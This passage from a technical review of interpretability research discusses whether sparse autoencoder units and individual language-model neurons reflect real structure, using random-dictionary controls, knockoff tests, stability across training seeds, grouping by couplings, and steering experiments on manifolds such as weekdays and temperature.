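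Another control keeps the trained model but replaces the autoencoder's learned weights with random ones. Even a random dictionary can produce local fields on a circle. Suppose the circle is centred at the origin of a 4,096-dimensional space, and an encoder has 32,768 random directions and keeps only the most active unit. About 15 units will be the most active somewhere on the circle, each on a single arc 25° wide on average, and the arcs will cover the circle without overlapping. This untrained code would be a clear case of shattering by the measures of spread and overlap.

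The random dictionary reconstructs the circle poorly despite its local tuning. Its atoms are nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle, so even the best-placed atom explains less than 1% of the variance. Local tuning is therefore weak evidence unless the same units also reconstruct the manifold well.

### Knockoff tests for chance matches

When researchers test thousands of units against one label, some units match it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these false discoveries with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each unit, the method generates a copy that has the same correlations with the other units but adds no information about the label. A classifier predicts the label from the real units and the copies. If a unit has no link to the label, its copy is equally likely to receive the larger weight. The number of copies that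 outweigh their units by some margin therefore estimates how many units outweigh their copies by that margin through chance.

The test used an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar examined the 512 most active of 32,768 units and set the expected share of false discoveries at 10%. The method selected 129 units, whose weights exceeded those of their copies by at least 0.158. At this setting, the rule allows at most 11 units whose copies have the larger weight by at least that much.

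The test doesn't show that the remaining three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A unit that detects horror films could reflect something real in the model and still carry no information about whether the reviewer liked the film. The method also tends to reject redundant units, because a unit has to add information beyond what the others provide. If two units for praise always had identical activity, neither would add anything to the other. In a diluted code, many useful units could fail the test for this reason.

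Passing the test is not evidence of a local field either, since the highest-ranked unit was active on 74% of the sentences. The guarantee on false discoveries is also approximate here, because the method generates its copies as if activities were Gaussian, but most activities in a sparse code are zero.

### Agreement between training runs

If a unit reflects something in the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units across seeds. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders with an l1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose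 concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features that the model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and k = 64, and measured how often each unit recurred across runs. They counted two units as a match if their atoms had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a unit had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Most units recurred in either nearly every run or almost none, and the first group was larger.

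These matches cannot be due to chance. GPT-2's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, where a random atom's best match among 16,384 others has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

Stability also depends on how many units may be active at once (k). According to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of units were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256, after training on a billion tokens. Stability rose with training at the two lower settings but stayed near zero at k = 256. Some of the TopK autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama also used k = 256, so their individual units may be especially hard to reproduce.

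Researchers may not need many runs to identify the reliable units. In the same study, six statistics from a single run predicted stability at k = 64 with an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen stable unit ranked above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time.

The stable units in GPT-2 also mattered more to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues compared units that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs with units that recurred in at most 5%. They silenced four times as many unstable units as stable ones, because the unstable units were less active. Silencing the stable units still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

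Stable and unstable units also had different kinds of explanation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable units and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. Given only the explanation, GPT-5 could tell whether a unit was stable with 88% accuracy. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a model one unit at a time, because the stable units also account for most of the units' total contribution.

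A unit that appears in one run but not another may still reflect real structure, because different runs can divide the same subspace differently. The atoms of unstable units filled fewer dimensions than those of stable units, and different runs found largely the same subspace. In synthetic data with known features, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace without finding the individual features.

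Bhalla and colleagues offer a specific version of this explanation, in which several tilings of a manifold are equally good and each run settles on a different one. This can't explain instability on a finely tiled circle under Gerasimov and colleagues' matching rule. If two runs each place eight evenly spaced atoms on a circle, every atom is within 22.5° of one in the other run. Their cosine similarity is then at least 0.92, so every unit counts as stable. But a unit that counts as stable can still have a different receptive field in each run. If the fields are separate 45° arcs, two matched units may share only a third of the inputs that activate either.

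The explanation works better in higher dimensions. On a sphere in ten dimensions, with 100 random atoms per run, only about 56% of atoms would have a match. The unstable units in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. No single circle or helix spans that many dimensions, though many separate manifolds together could.

Stability across training runs also has limits as evidence about the model. The runs share their training data, architecture and sparsity constraint, so they can produce the same artefact. A unit for a common token might reappear just as reliably in autoencoders trained on a network with random weights. Retraining the autoencoder rules out accidents of initialisation, but we need to run the method on an untrained network to see what it would find without any learning in the model.

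### Agreement on the shape of a manifold

Different autoencoders are more alike in how they capture the shape of a manifold than in their individual units. Bhalla and colleagues compared their Llama autoencoders using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two collections of vectors. Across architectures, the atoms matched poorly and activities on random inputs matched only slightly better, but activities on inputs from a single manifold matched well. The researchers present these comparisons as similarity maps and describe the differences in words, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

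Part of this agreement follows from accurate reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a code must preserve the geometry of the activations in some form to reconstruct them well. Two such codes for the circle of weekdays will therefore both contain the circle, however they divide it into units. A random dictionary might also agree with them, because random projections tend to preserve distances. Including one in the comparison would show how much of the agreement depends on training.

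Bhalla and colleagues' comparison also differs from that of Paulo and Belrose, who changed only the random seed. It covers different architectures, including SpaDE, whose atoms are landmarks rather than directions, so one would expect the atoms to disagree.

The result is still better evidence that the manifold exists in the model than that any single unit does. Researchers can see the weekday circle in the activations without training an autoencoder, whereas a unit for the arc between Tuesday and Wednesday depends on one particular code. But the large effect of context on the weekday vectors suggests that the manifold can also be partly an artefact of the chosen sentences.

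### Grouping units by their couplings

If the manifold is more reproducible than its units, an explanation could describe groups of units instead of individual ones. To find these groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising couplings from their test for dilution.

Simple correlation would mix up direct and indirect links. Suppose a date unit is active on half of all inputs. A weekday unit and a month unit are each active on half of the inputs where the date unit is active and on a tenth of the others, and within each group they are independent of each other. The weekday and month units are then active together on 13% of all inputs, compared with 9% if they were unrelated. Their correlation is positive, but their Ising coupling is zero because the date unit fully accounts for the link.

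The procedure has four steps:

1. Record only whether each unit is active.
2. Fit the couplings by learning to predict each unit's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings.
3. Divide the units into communities that have strong couplings inside them and weak ones between them, ignoring the signs.
4. Keep a community if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its activities, as they should if the units describe one low-dimensional manifold.

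Ignoring the signs in the third step matters because units on the same manifold may either support or exclude one another.

| Regime | Number of units | Couplings within the group | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | Mostly positive | Clear |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative | Clear |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed | Unclear |

This procedure found groups for known variables in Llama and also the group for imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues treat the imprecision group as a hypothesis. Testing it would require labelled sentences and an intervention on the model, as it would for a single unit.

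Couplings may not be necessary to find such groups. In the small test with nine units from three known manifolds, a simpler measure, the probability that one unit is active given that another is, separated the groups about as well. Correlation between activity levels failed to separate them. The test was easy, because the researchers had already chosen the three best units for each manifold.

For weekdays and colours, projecting the model's activation vectors onto the space spanned by a group's atoms recovered the manifold's continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the units' activities directly. The units therefore helped to locate the right subspace, even though their activities were a less faithful picture of the manifold within it.

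Mixed selectivity undermines the method. For example, a unit that responds both to hot weather and to shades of red has strong couplings with the temperature group and the colour group, but the algorithm can place it in only one. With enough units like this, the two groups may merge. Dilution also makes grouping harder because its mixed couplings don't form clear communities. The Llama codes seem to have both problems, so grouping is least reliable where it is most needed.

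The theory behind the couplings also doesn't fully apply to TopK. A zero coupling is exactly equivalent to independence given the other units only if every combination of active units has nonzero probability, and TopK rules out any combination with more than k active units. The BatchTopK autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used for Llama is less restrictive. The couplings still recovered most of the structure in the synthetic tests, which used ordinary TopK, so the violation may not matter much in practice.

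### Steering along a manifold and steering one unit

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept by changing the model's activations and observing its predictions. Bhalla and colleagues did this for whole manifolds. They divided a variable such as temperature into five to ten ranges and calculated the average activation vector for each range, using enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance. They then moved one sentence's activation vector from each average to the next in small, equal steps. As they did so, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and predictably.

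The later layers of Llama therefore respond to this part of the activation vector. The experiment is weaker evidence that they use the manifold's curved shape. Temperatures lie along a line, so moving along a single direction would be enough. For weekdays, the path between two averages is a straight line whose midpoint lies at about 90% of the circle's radius. A gradual change in the scores for "Wednesday" and "Thursday" would change their probabilities smoothly even if the model had only seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest. The experiment also lacks a random-subspace control like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for the character count.

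Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one local unit often fails because it pushes the activation vector off the manifold. They do not test this, but the weekday circle shows how it could happen. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, and each day has one unit whose atom points to it. The input is a Wednesday, and a researcher wants to change it to Tuesday.

| Change to the code | Angle from Tuesday | Distance from centre |
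|---|---|---|
| None | 51° | 1.0 |
| Add 1 to the Tuesday unit | 26° | 1.8 |
| Add 3 to the Tuesday unit | 12° | 3.7 |
| Silence Wednesday and set Tuesday to 1 | 0° | 1.0 |

Adding activity to the Tuesday unit turns the vector towards Tuesday but also makes it much too long. Replacing the Wednesday unit's activity with the Tuesday unit's gives exactly the right result. The problem in this example comes from adding activity to one unit while leaving the others unchanged, not from the unit's local field. Replacement is harder in a diluted code. If 24 units each cover 90° of the circle, moving from Wednesday to Tuesday means silencing three or four units, activating three or four others and adjusting the rest.

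In a simplex code, the replacement is automatic because raising one unit's activity to 1 reduces all the others to zero. The decoder then returns that unit's landmark, which should resemble a real input if the distance penalty has kept the landmark near the data. But if the landmark stands for Tuesdays in March, the intervention changes the month as well as the day.

A direct test would compare three ways of steering the same sentences: adding to one local unit, replacing the activities of the whole group, and moving between averages. For each, one would measure how far the result lies from the manifold, whether the prediction about the day changes correctly, and how much unrelated predictions change. Bhalla and colleagues tested only movement between averages, so the claimed advantage over single units still rests on a geometric argument.

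Steering with single directions can work well when the goal is a general behaviour rather than a particular point on a manifold. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering with these neurons' output vectors changed behaviour about as well as methods that require training. The neurons also detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

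### Individual neurons in language models

These neurons are the hidden units of the language model's own MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the model's running activation vector. This fixed vector plays the same role as an atom in an autoencoder. Ordinary training puts no explicit penalty or limit on how many neurons are active, so selective neurons would suggest that selectivity doesn't require a sparsity constraint.

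In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that most neurons are selective enough to understand individually. The evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact share depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

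That neuron shows how a unit can have one function without having one small receptive field. It responds strongly to only one topic and weakly to related ones, so the apparent size of its field depends on the activity threshold.

Cammarata also retrained an old image classifier, InceptionV1, with architectural changes that help deep layers to learn. With the same model size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. As the network was made larger, a single neuron that covered many kinds of car gave way to separate neurons for specific cars. Similarly, the receptive fields of autoencoder units on a circle narrow as the number of units grows, but here no sparsity penalty on the activities drives the change.

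*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activities to zero on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one function or one whose causal effect far outweighed that of the others, although the researchers accept that some have several unrelated functions. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and used these to predict the neurons' activity. Replacing a neuron's activity with the prediction repaired 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, relative to the most that their method could repair.

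These tests go well beyond reading the top-activating examples, because they check both a neuron's activity and its effect. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this figure is easy to overrate. If the judge misjudges 5% of each kind of passage, and the neuron is active in one ordinary passage out of a hundred, only about 16% of the ordinary passages it picks out would activate the neuron.

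The activity of the model in this study is also partly constrained, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons and leaves the others unused. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the result holds more widely, using 23 open models, 17 of them without such groups. It measured the share of neurons each model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore have to cover far more neurons in a larger model.

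*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and uses neurons to trace the circuits that cause a model's outputs. Neurons have a clear advantage for this purpose because they are part of the model's own computation and can't be artifacts of a second network. Their proposed meanings still need testing.

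In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus on what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

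A single unit can have a simple explanation without having a local receptive field. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" to the output both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little else in common, so the neuron's receptive field would look scattered. Its automatic description, which is based on what activates it, does not mention John, but its contribution to the output is easy to state and the same in both cases.

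Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center disputes the optimistic reading, objecting that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models (quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the audits, since one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components. Cammarata's results for InceptionV1 suggest that architecture may account for part of the disagreement.

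Whether an explanation should use single units or groups also depends on the concept. If Llama stores the weekdays as seven separate states, a unit that detects Tuesday could completely explain one of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single unit for the character count covers only a range of about 20 characters, and the model has to locate the end of the line more precisely than that. Explaining how it does so requires including neighbouring units, because the relative activity of two overlapping units gives a finer position than either unit alone.
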